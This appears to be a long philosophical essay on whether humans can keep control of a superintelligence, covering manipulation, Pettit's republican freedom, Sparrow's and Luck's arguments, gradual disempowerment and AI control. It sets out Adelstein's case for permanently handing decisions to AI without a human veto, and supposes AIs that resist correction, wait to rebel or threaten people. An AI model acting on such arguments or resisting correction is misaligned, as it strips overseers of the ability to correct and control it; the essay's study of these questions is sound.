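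The opening post of a 2022 forum debate, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, describes two views and asks whether anyone holds a position between them. On the first view, human control must be an illusion, because an AI that understood people well enough could bring about any outcome it liked through their own decisions. On the second, people could keep real control by limiting the AI's power or shielding their decision-making from it. One reply says the answer depends on how much the AI cares about details. If it acted on every slight preference, such as for someone to sip her water at 10:04:22 instead of 10:04:25, people would have lost all control. But it might leave some slack and let people do things it could have improved on. Another reply suggests an AI that could manipulate people but has no wish to, like a genie that hears a wish without influencing it and grants it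 in the intended spirit.

Predicting someone's choice doesn't seem to be enough to control it. A baker who knows that a regular customer will ask for rye has no control over her, but he would have some if he had laid out the shop so that she would ask for whatever he needed to sell. An honest list and a manipulative one could contain the same three hotels, but they differ in what would have changed them. The traveler is in control if the AI would have shown her other hotels had she wanted a sea view, while the AI is in control if it would have done so only had it wanted her to stay somewhere else.

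A superintelligence that foresees the effect of every possible list has a harder problem. It knows what she will pick from any list it shows her, so even showing her an honest list amounts to choosing for her. It could avoid this by settling the rule for making lists before consulting the forecast, for instance by showing the cheapest option first or letting her set the order. A participant in the forum debate goes further and imagines an AI that deliberately limits its ability to predict what people will do. In both proposals, as with Yudkowsky's stable rules, the AI gives up some of its power to produce good results so that people's choices can produce them. But the woman couldn't tell from the list whether the AI had kept to the rule, so she would need some other way to check how the AI worked.

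### The case for handing over the major decisions

If people's choices are so easy to steer and so often mistaken, it might be better to let machines make the important ones openly. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decision-making, and says that either can happen without the other. A president could rely completely on an AI's advice and still sign the orders herself.

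Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, would hand over choosing as well as work. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), written while he was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, he argues that AI systems could be more virtuous than human leaders, better at judging difficult questions and much faster. He says people should first have strong evidence that the systems are aligned, have coherent values and are good at moral philosophy. The systems should also be willing to change their minds for good reasons, and should have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

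His main reason is that people make moral errors. Nearly all past societies did things that now seem monstrous, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. He suspects that people are wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and fears that they will also ignore digital minds, which could one day vastly outnumber humans. Advice from AI wouldn't be enough, because people tend to disregard moral advice they dislike, and the remaining errors are likely to be the ones they least want to correct. He argues that a human veto wouldn't help either, just as letting a rank amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve his chess.

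This is the bottom row of the off-switch table, where the fallible person's veto stops more good actions than bad ones. The comparison works for chess because everyone agrees that the aim is to win. If moral questions also have right answers, and the AI is better at finding them, then human votes are poor evidence of what is right. But people who vote on the future of their town are also exercising authority over it, which the amateur doesn't have over Carlsen's game.

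Adelstein anticipates this objection and finds it plausible that democratic participation has value only for its results, since we elect representatives to decide for us and don't let children vote. But voters can dismiss their representatives and children eventually get the vote, while adults who permanently handed over their decisions would have no way to take them back. He adds that even if a say in government does matter for its own sake, stripping one person of it would be worthwhile if billions of others benefited. That is consistent with his utilitarianism, but people who think of a vote as a right will not accept that a large enough benefit to others justifies taking it away.

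Adelstein's argument about digital minds is harder to answer, because it concerns who has the right to decide as well as who would get better results. If such minds have interests of their own, humans have no better claim than they do to decide everything. If each of them gets a vote, they will eventually make nearly all the decisions, without anyone having departed from liberal principles. The argument depends on digital minds having moral status. It also justifies sharing power with all of them, wise or not, rather than putting the wisest AI in charge. And if a company could create a billion digital voters, the company might gain the power instead.

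He also offers a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. Many people might feel they had lost very little, because their plans don't extend beyond the solar system. They would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, but would still decide about nearly everything they now care about.

The woman shows whether the machine was right about the lamp by keeping it or sending it back, but no test that simple would show whether an AI was good enough at moral philosophy. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, though he thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do philosophy well. He discussed the problem with Fin Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast in September 2026. One idea was to train several AI systems with different standards of evidence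 and see whether they reached the same conclusions. Moorhouse doubted that schemes in which AI repeatedly evaluates itself would work well enough. Agreement among the systems would be some evidence, but if they were trained on much the same human writing, they could share its mistakes.

A handover of decisions might come well before deep redundancy. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* guesses that people would then be pretty busy, and rejects the idea that everyone could go on holiday. They would be in the opposite position to the retired ferry owner, with plenty of useful work but little say over its purpose.

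So a lot depends on whether people could change their minds. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes that AI systems deal with urgent risks while preserving people's options and keeping humans in control in the longer run. Adelstein also thinks an early handover should ideally be reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But he thinks irreversibility also counts against keeping humans in control, because people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doesn't think it's obvious that leaving power with humans, when it may later pass to AI, is less risky than giving it to AI, when it may later pass back.

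Handing control to an AI seems harder to reverse than keeping it. People who keep control can still hand it over next year, unless they first destroy themselves or make some other choice permanent. Once they have handed it over, they can take it back only if the AI complies or they can force it to.

Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed the alternative, that we "tie ourselves to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. People might likewise want to stop themselves from taking power back from the AI in a fit of prejudice, perhaps because it had given rights to digital minds. But Ulysses knew which temptation he was guarding against, and the sailors untied him once the ship had passed the island. A permanent handover would allow no such release, and it would bind people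 who had never agreed to it.

People would hand power to this AI because it was better than they were at recognising moral mistakes, and it might well think that taking power back was such a mistake. The legal process for reversing the handover would be useful only if the AI obeyed it even when it disagreed.

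## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would still be a master

An AI that handed power back whenever people asked, but only because it chose to, would resemble a slave owner who lets his slaves do as they like. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, hold that these slaves are not free even if they live as they wish for years, because the owner could change his mind at any time. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that everyone living alongside a superintelligence would be unfree for the same reason, however kind it was.

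### Pettit's account of freedom

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton and the best-known modern republican. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that the Romans contrasted the slave, who depended on the will of a master or *dominus*, with the free person, who could make a standard range of choices whatever anyone else wished. In a 1997 book that Sparrow quotes, Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

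1. It is able to interfere.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Interference includes penalties, deception and credible threats as well as force. Suppose a worker wants to speak at a political meeting. Her employer interferes if he locks her in the office that evening, docks her pay for going, or falsely tells her that the organisers have cancelled it. He also interferes if he credibly threatens to stop her from going or to penalise her for it.

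Even very sensible people can hold arbitrary power in Pettit's sense, because he doesn't use the word to mean "unreasonable". In 1997 he called interference arbitrary if the person responsible chose it at his own pleasure, without having to consider the interests or opinions of those it affected. He now uses the word to mean roughly "unchecked". Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on his terms, so she doesn't dominate him. She would dominate him if she imposed the same wait because she herself had decided it would do him good.

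A master can dominate people without ever using his power. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, imagines open doors and a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at any time. Someone who walks through a door goes where she wants, but only because the doorkeeper lets her. Isaiah Berlin also compared freedom to open doors, but he required only that nobody had shut them. Thomas Hobbes required even less. He thought a person was unfree only if something stopped her from doing what she wanted, which implies that a prisoner could become free by coming to want to stay in his cell.

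Pettit's example of a kind master is Torvald in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose power over his wife Nora comes from the law and customs of the time. Pettit thinks Nora would need a law that took this power away even if Torvald felt only goodwill towards her and regretted having it.

For Philip Pettit, people are free enough if they pass the "eyeball test", meaning they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test covers basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, moving house and making contracts, and doesn't require protection against every slight. It depends on whether people have good reason to fear or defer, not on how they feel. A tenant who laughs at his landlord's jokes because he needs his lease renewed fails the test, while a shy man who blushes in front of everyone may pass.

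Pettit thinks a state can be vastly stronger than any of its citizens without dominating them. Citizens have to share control over it fairly equally, through elections, courts, protest and a constitution that divides power between bodies that check each other. If the government then decides to build a prison behind a woman's house, she should have reason to think it was tough luck and not ill will toward her. So a superintelligence would be a master if people couldn't control how it used its strength, not just because it was stronger or cleverer than they were.

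### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might one day get control for good, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Researchers have since worked on how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow thinks they have paid too little attention to what is wrong with being a pet. His argument runs:

1. People have strong reason to want to be free.
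2. They are not free if another agent can interfere in their choices at will, however well it treats them.
3. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices.
4. People couldn't restrain or remove it, so it could interfere at will.
5. So people would not be free even under a friendly superintelligence.

He concludes that they have strong reason to halt research that might lead to one.

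Sparrow's argument depends most on premise 4, which he takes from the people he is criticising. They generally assume that a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit its power, and that is why they want it to be friendly. If engineers found a reliable way to keep control of it, the premise would be false and the argument would fail.

Sparrow expects a superintelligence to fail the eyeball test as well, because people would have reason to keep it happy, as dogs and cats do with whoever feeds them. People would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

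One reply is that the AI might only carry out people's wishes. It would ask them what they wanted, listen to their debates and then find the best means, like a civil service that takes orders from a parliament. Sparrow grants that this reply has some merit, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which requires rulers both to listen to citizens and to lose power if they fail to convince them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort. A superintelligence that listened would meet only the first requirement. People would be in the position of the attentive king's subject, who gets his August holiday because the king happens to care what he wants.

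Another reply is that a superintelligence's makers could fix its goals so that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican intuitions. He answers that if the machine did want to harm people, it could, so they would still depend on its will. They would be free only if its design made it *impossible* for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with that limit would be a genuine agent. He also fears that fixed goals would increase the risk of a disaster, because the machine's idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

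Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances do well to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise this as a threat, so he doesn't claim that freedom outweighs everything. His argument is about whether to build a superintelligence, and it doesn't imply that a friendly one would be as bad as a hostile one.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People fly despite the risk of a crash because they will normally arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Likewise, if the best possible result of building a superintelligence is life as its pets, and that life is worse than life without one, there is no need to calculate the chance of extinction before deciding against it.

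Luck then puts God in place of the AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne infers that God is also perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him. On Pettit's account, this would be domination even though God is good, because interference for a person's own good still dominates her if she has no control over it. Considering everyone's preferences before sending a flood wouldn't change this, and nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow's premises are right, people should want God not to exist. Luck addresses this argument to "pro-theists", who would like there to be a God whether or not they believe in one, and who therefore have to reject at least one of the premises.

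Not everyone will find the conclusion absurd. The atheist Christopher Hitchens, who compared heaven to North Korea, would have accepted it happily. It is also less startling if freedom is one good among several, because Sparrow's premises then show only that people have *a* reason to want God not to exist. A believer could agree but think that love, justice and eternal life outweigh that reason. It would follow that people should, on balance, want God not to exist only if freedom outweighed everything else, which Sparrow doesn't assume.

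The analogy holds for power, since anyone who thinks unchecked power is enough to make a master can't exempt God for being good. But Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas an AI would be good only if its makers had succeeded, and they could be wrong about that. A superintelligence would also exist only because someone chose to build it, which isn't true of God. A company that built one would put billions of people under a power they had never agreed to, and those people could hold this against the company even if the AI treated them perfectly.

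Luck himself suggests revising the first premise, that we should want to be free. He imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people create technologies that slowly corrupt them, until they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their life of luxury. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests and stops people from doing this. The second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

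Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something can still stop them when that is right. Such a power would weigh the cost to freedom each time it considered intervening. It would leave alone a parent who scolded a child slightly too harshly, but stop one who burned the child with a cigarette. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that nobody could remove parents' arbitrary power over their children without sacrificing more important things, such as care and intimacy. She thinks we should look for the least dominating way to raise children. Luck isn't particularly confident that a real superintelligence would be the kind of agent that can dominate anyone.

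His examples are good evidence that somebody should be able to stop people from harming others, but they don't show that whoever has this power must be a master. Police can arrest the parent with the cigarette without dominating him, if he shares control of the law with other citizens. Shared control wouldn't be enough in Luck's story, because the corruption has spread to all the citizens. But people could tell the AI in advance to prevent any attack on other civilisations, as the drinker tells his friend to hold back the key. The AI would then need one power that people had given it, rather than a general power to overrule them. Their descendants might still complain that they had never agreed to it. Parents are also a poor model for permanent rule, since the law limits what they may do and their children eventually grow up.

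### An AI that could disobey but never would

Suppose a superintelligence always follows people's instructions and would let them shut it down or change its goals. It would succeed if it tried to disobey, but it never will try, whatever happens. It might be unable to try, and on Pettit's theory that affects whether it is a master.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, Pettit holds that in human cases only an external check ends domination, unless something internal, such as a deep-seated neurosis, disables the person with power. A guard who faints at the thought of blood can't stab a prisoner, even if he has a knife and a strong arm. If he merely thought stabbing was wrong, he still could, because people may act against their moral views out of weakness or malice, as Pettit notes in a passage that Simpson quotes. So for Pettit, a good conscience, much like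 kindness, doesn't end domination.

An AI's obedience could be of either sort. One AI might reconsider every day whether to obey and always decide that it should, while another might never treat disobedience as an option, whatever arguments it heard. The two could behave identically for a thousand years. The first is a kind master that consistently chooses to obey. The second is more like the guard who faints, because its obedience doesn't depend on its continuing to approve of obeying, and it seems fair to call that a constraint.

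Sparrow's doubt that such a machine would be an agent does little to support his argument. Luck points out that a decent person is still an agent even though they can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun. And on Pettit's theory only agents can dominate, so a machine that wasn't an agent couldn't be a master.

But people might not be free even if the AI's disposition could never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a thought experiment by Gwilym David Blunt, in which a legislator programs automatons to enforce his will against a subordinate group, makes it impossible to reprogram them, and dies. The automatons have no whims and nobody alive controls them, yet the group is hardly free. An AI with permanently fixed goals might be much gentler, but people would still be living under its makers' idea of what was good for them, so it matters whether people can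 still change the AI's goals.

| Why the AI obeys or behaves well | Can it set this aside? | Can people change it? | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers to | Yes | Only if it lets them | A kind slave owner |
| Its makers fixed its goals for good | No | No | The dead legislator, through his automatons |
| Its makers built it to obey the company | No | Only the company can | An overseer who answers to a slave owner |
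| Its makers built it to obey the public | No | Yes | A friend with the key who can't break her promise |

People clearly escape domination only in the last case. Whether they gave the AI its disposition themselves matters much less. Elderly parents who live in their kind son's house depend on his will, even though they formed his character. People who trained an AI to be obedient and then lost the ability to retrain it would be in a similar position.

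Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines why a superintelligence might accept correction rather than resist it. It might value accepting correction, but giving it that value is part of the unsolved alignment problem. Its architecture might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this for such a capable system. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would lack the abilities that define a superintelligence. Rost leaves open the possibility that the AI would decide to accept correction because human trust helps it govern well. That would be welcome, but further reasoning could presumably lead it to change its mind.

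Rost compares this with the Roman dictators, to whom the Senate gave full authority for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. He could have tried to stay, but the people around him expected him to go and could have punished him for refusing. People might not be able to put this kind of pressure on a superintelligence. Republicans who find that an institution dominates people usually want to reform it, but Rost argues that there is nothing to reform when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. He thinks Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and needs new work before it can cover this case.

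That criticism may be unfair to the theory, which gives a fairly clear answer if an AI can't set aside its obedience and the public can still revise the AI's goals. But the gap in ability makes it hard to tell whether anyone has built such an AI.

Simpson thinks Pettit's rule asks too much even of human beings. He imagines a Dalit man, from the castes that others used to call untouchable, drawing water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. The man is strong and carries a knife, so no villager could hurt him alone, but a few together could. All the villagers now reject the caste system, and only their convictions protect him. Pettit's rule doesn't count convictions as a check, so under it he is still not free. The same is true of anyone whose neighbours could gang up on them. Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's good character. If so, it isn't obvious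 why freedom couldn't rest partly on an AI's good character too.

Pettit replies to such objections by distinguishing a power that someone has from a power that someone might come to have. If the villagers have no plan to attack and don't know that others would back them, no group has power over the Dalit, although such a group might form. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan that would let them attack cyclists together. Even if this reply succeeds for the villagers, it wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, which would be a single agent that knew its own strength and made its own plans. Relying on its character would also be riskier than relying on the villagers'. If one villager went back to his old views, the rest could protect the Dalit, but nobody could protect people from a superintelligence that changed its mind.

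Pettit gives two reasons to worry about a master: he may interfere, and people are under his power whether he does or not. If an AI will never disobey, only the second reason remains. That reason is serious under a human master, because his slaves have to flatter him and watch his moods. But people who *knew* that an AI would never disobey would have no reason to do either. They could face it without fear or deference, so it is hard to see how they would be slaves in more than name.

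People would have to know that the AI couldn't disobey, though, and such an AI might look just like one that is waiting for a better moment to rebel. Years of good behaviour would not show which it was. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Nora has lived with Torvald for eight years when a blackmailer threatens to reveal that she forged a signature to get a loan. She is sure Torvald will take the blame. Instead he calls her a criminal and says he won't let her bring up their children.

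### Masters who need their servants

People can be needed and still have a master, as prisoners in labour camps do. Roman slaves managed estates, taught their owners' children and practised medicine, and many owners could hardly have done without them.

A superintelligence might leave people plenty of purposeful work and still be their master. If patients wanted human nurses, for example, a nurse could be indispensable on her ward while the AI remained able to read her letters, freeze her bank account or move her to another city whenever it chose.

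Something similar may already be happening without superintelligence. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms threaten republican liberty because they can influence the thoughts and actions of people who don't notice the influence and have little power over the algorithms. Many of those people have jobs. If the algorithms aren't agents, Pettit would presumably say the companies behind them are the masters.

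## Whether people who are not needed can keep power

A master who depends on his servants has to keep them alive, and it helps him if they don't hate him. Servants can refuse to work, taxpayers can refuse to pay, and soldiers can mutiny. Once machines do everything better, people have nothing useful to withhold. They might still keep power through their votes, property and legal rights, but only if governments and companies honour these. Governments and companies may have done so in the past partly because they needed the people who had them.

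### Losing power without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI ever rebelled and each one did what its owner asked. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
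3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one makes the others worse.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The part of step 2 about human work is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people to work. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. So firms mostly employ people to make things for people. If machines did the work, the money would by default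 go to whoever owned them, and firms would lose interest in what people without wages wanted.

People could lose power without anyone intending it. A company that has a person check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide. Young people won't spend ten years learning a profession that a machine is about to take over, so firms will rely on machines even more. Workers might feel most secure shortly before they lose their bargaining power, because wages may be a poor warning. Comparative advantage could keep wages up for a while, and in a simplified model in the paper, they rise at first, then collapse before machines can do everything.

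States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive to their subjects. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse to shoot. Robots would refuse only if somebody had built them to. A government with good enough AI might also foresee a protest and prevent it.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI could keep such an ideology going without human believers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the data that companies use to train new models. Other companies'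 models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because it was easy for AI models to reproduce.

An obvious answer is that one system can correct another. If companies stop paying wages, for example, the government can tax them and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state. The government would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes, so they would lose one means of putting pressure on it just as they came to depend on it for their income. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax.

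*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI goes on improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. People might interrupt this process, but Kulveit and colleagues think that would take international coordination, because if one country gave up the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence, the strongest economies could end up being those of countries that hadn't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

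Competition explains why institutions would stop needing people, but whether they would then stop serving them depends on step 3. Some evidence for that step comes from countries where the government gets its money from oil or minerals.

### The evidence from oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Many such countries have served their citizens poorly, a pattern known as the resource curse. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called the corresponding danger from AI the "intelligence curse". If governments and companies earn their money from AI, they have no financial reason to educate people, employ them or keep them healthy. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and people have to pump it, while AI keeps improving and could also replace officials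 and soldiers.

The Democratic Republic of Congo is a popular but not very good example of a country whose mineral wealth lets its government neglect its people. It has an estimated $24 trillion worth of minerals, and in 2024 nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. But those minerals are untapped, so they don't free the government from needing taxpayers, and the World Bank attributes much of the poverty to a long history of war and authoritarian rule.

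Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and between 1995 and 2014 both earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, the death rate among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so that can't explain why Oman's people fared better. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that rulers of oil states share the money when they fear a revolt.

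This is only mildly encouraging. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis got their hospitals because they could still threaten the sultan, and an AI police force might remove that threat. The hospitals also didn't give Omanis power. In the terms used earlier for control, Omanis had a good deal of success, but the sultan kept the final say.

Norway's oil fund holds over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and Norwegians can vote out the government that manages it. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that had been fairly democratic beforehand did not.

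So a government that doesn't need its citizens' money can still answer to them if strong institutions came first. But Norway is a weak test of deep redundancy. Oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, so the state still relies on taxpayers, and its judges, soldiers and tax inspectors are all people. No oil state has yet done without people altogether, so the evidence supports the claim that less need makes neglect more likely, but it doesn't show what happens when the need falls to zero.

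### What would enforce people's claims

Pensioners have power even though nobody needs them to work, but this seems to be partly because they have allies whose work is needed. Politicians are afraid to cut pensions. If a government tried to take the vote away from everyone over seventy, it would need clerks to strike the names off, judges to allow it and police to deal with the protests. Most of these workers have elderly parents or hope to grow old themselves, so they have reason to side with pensioners, and the government can't manage without them. If everyone had retired, pensioners would have no such allies.

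Voting gives people whose work is not needed another source of power. Politicians need pensioners' votes to win elections, whether or not anyone needs the pensioners' work. The law creates that need, and could continue to do so in a solved world as long as whoever carried out the law obeyed it.

A robot policeman built to refuse unlawful orders could be more dependable than a frightened nineteen-year-old conscript. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials appeal to governments because, if successfully controlled, they don't challenge authority out of personal conviction. Somebody has to choose which kind to build, and citizens have the best chance of insisting on the law-abiding kind while their government still depends on soldiers who could refuse to fire. Similarly, Norwegians had the best chance of securing their oil money because they already had parliament and the courts.

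People could also keep what they own after their work is no longer needed. The retired owner of the ferry company does no work, and everyone could live on shares in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital won't be enough to keep power in a period of rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison fits people who own houses and farmland better than those who own part of the AI companies, since an aristocrat who owned a large stake in the cotton mills would presumably have done well.

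Even a good portfolio can become a smaller share of the world's wealth. Suppose people own 90% of that wealth and AI-run firms that answer to nobody own the other 10%. People spend much of what they earn, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. The firms reinvest everything and grow by 20%. After 17 years, people are more than twice as rich but own less than half of the total. After 30 years, they are four times as rich as at the start and own 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence over what the economy is for. The disempowerment becomes absolute if the firms bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live.

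A law against firms that answer to nobody would prevent this, if enforced. Another remedy would be to give people AI representatives that invest as skillfully as the firms do. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, examined this hope, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that, in certain board games, the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could copy it.

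Suppose people hold 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI holds 1%. Suppose also that the people are divided into 99 groups with 1% each, and that every group has a loyal AI as capable as the misaligned one. Each group can then do whatever the misaligned AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should on average end up with as much as the misaligned AI, so people as a whole keep 99%.

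This is the best of the replies because it doesn't depend on anyone needing the people it is meant to protect. Each person's AI representative protects her interests because its makers built it to, and it is as strong as those it has to deal with. But the argument is about people keeping the share they already have, so it doesn't help those who have no wealth to begin with. People also need representatives as good as anyone else's, and the companies that develop AI often have stronger models than the ones they sell. People would therefore have to make sure that both wealth and AI were distributed fairly before they became redundant.

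It is also hard for a representative to be both loyal and competitive. If its client tells it to sell her shares in robot factories and buy a vineyard, it can either obey her and fall behind or overrule her. The misaligned AI has no client to slow it down, and its goal may be simpler. A developer can easily check whether an AI has made more money, but not whether it has given someone a good life over fifty years, so training may produce AIs that are better at making money than at looking after people.

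The symmetry can fail even between equals if one side has more to lose. Suppose people and a rival AI are equally strong, and each can launch an attack that has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining everything for both. People move first. If neither side attacks, each has an even chance of winning. People value winning at 3, ruin at 0, and a world run by the rival at 2, because life there would be tolerable. The rival values winning at 3 and everything else at 0.

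If people wait, the rival compares attacking, worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it, with holding back, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and attacks. People can work this out in advance, so they face these options:

| What people do | What follows | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Attack first | 60% chance that they win, 40% chance of ruin | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Wait | The rival attacks: 60% chance that it wins, 40% chance of ruin | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
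| Give in | The rival runs the world | 2 |

People give in to the rival's threats. They could copy its strategy, but that would be worse for them because, unlike the rival, they care about what happens if they lose. A peace that both sides kept would have been worth 2.5 to them. So AI representatives can protect people from being outcompeted more easily than from being threatened, and people would be safest if nobody hostile ever held even a small share of the power to threaten them.

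### An overseer who can't keep up

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that people might not be in control even if all the AI systems are loyal and there is no rival. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He counts control as meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be so much faster than people, and its thinking so much deeper and more complex, that control would be impossible or meaningless.

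He compares people to a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff live through 400 hours, or more than two weeks. The staff mean well, but they can't stop work for two weeks whenever they have a question. They find ways to bypass her, and eventually the company runs without her. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, found the analogy persuasive in *Import AI 435* (2025).

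Rulers have been slower than their subordinates before. Around 1800, a letter from the East India Company's directors in London took roughly half a year to reach Calcutta. Richard Wellesley, the governor-general, used the delay to fight expensive wars of conquest that the directors disliked. They removed him in 1805, so they had some authority over who governed, but by then he had conquered much of India, and the Company kept it. His speed mattered most for decisions that nobody could easily undo, such as these conquests.

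An aligned AI could behave better than Wellesley. If people wanted it to consult them before doing anything irreversible, it would stop and wait, even if the wait felt like a year. But waiting puts people at a disadvantage when their competitors don't wait. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects that companies run by AI might operate much faster than those run by people, and he thinks the same might apply to armies and governments. A general whose AI waits for his approval may lose to an opponent whose AI acts without it. So speed threatens control mainly through competition, and an agreement among the competitors could slow them all down.

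Complexity is harder to deal with, because more time won't help the chief executive if she can't follow the proposal at all. She could still judge some of the results, like the ferry owner who signed a battery contract she didn't understand. She would therefore fail the first of Aguirre's five conditions and might keep the other four, though she often wouldn't know what she was stopping or changing. Aguirre allows that engineers may be able to build controlled superintelligence by formally proving the properties of their systems and expanding the systems' abilities very gradually. He says this would require developers to reverse nearly all their current priorities.

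### Two public demands for control

In the autumn of 2026, the pope and the heads of OpenAI both said that people must stay in control, but they meant rather different things.

At a meeting of AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV asked that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He feared that people whose names go onto a target list or into a border control database would become mere data points. He also opposed giving AI legal personhood, which could leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity".

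His concern is that a person should have the final say over particular decisions and answer for them. The people on the target list don't gain any control, but a human has to look at their case and can be blamed by others. This could survive deep redundancy, since a judge may keep the right to decide cases after machines have become better at it. But his wording leaves open how much the judge must do. He said that certain decisions must *never be delegated*, which is stricter than requiring oversight, because an official who oversees a decision may well have delegated it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that policymakers often confuse oversight with control, and they use "control" only for what people do in advance or while a system is running. Reviewing a drone strike the next morning might count as oversight, but it would come too late to help the person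 on the list.

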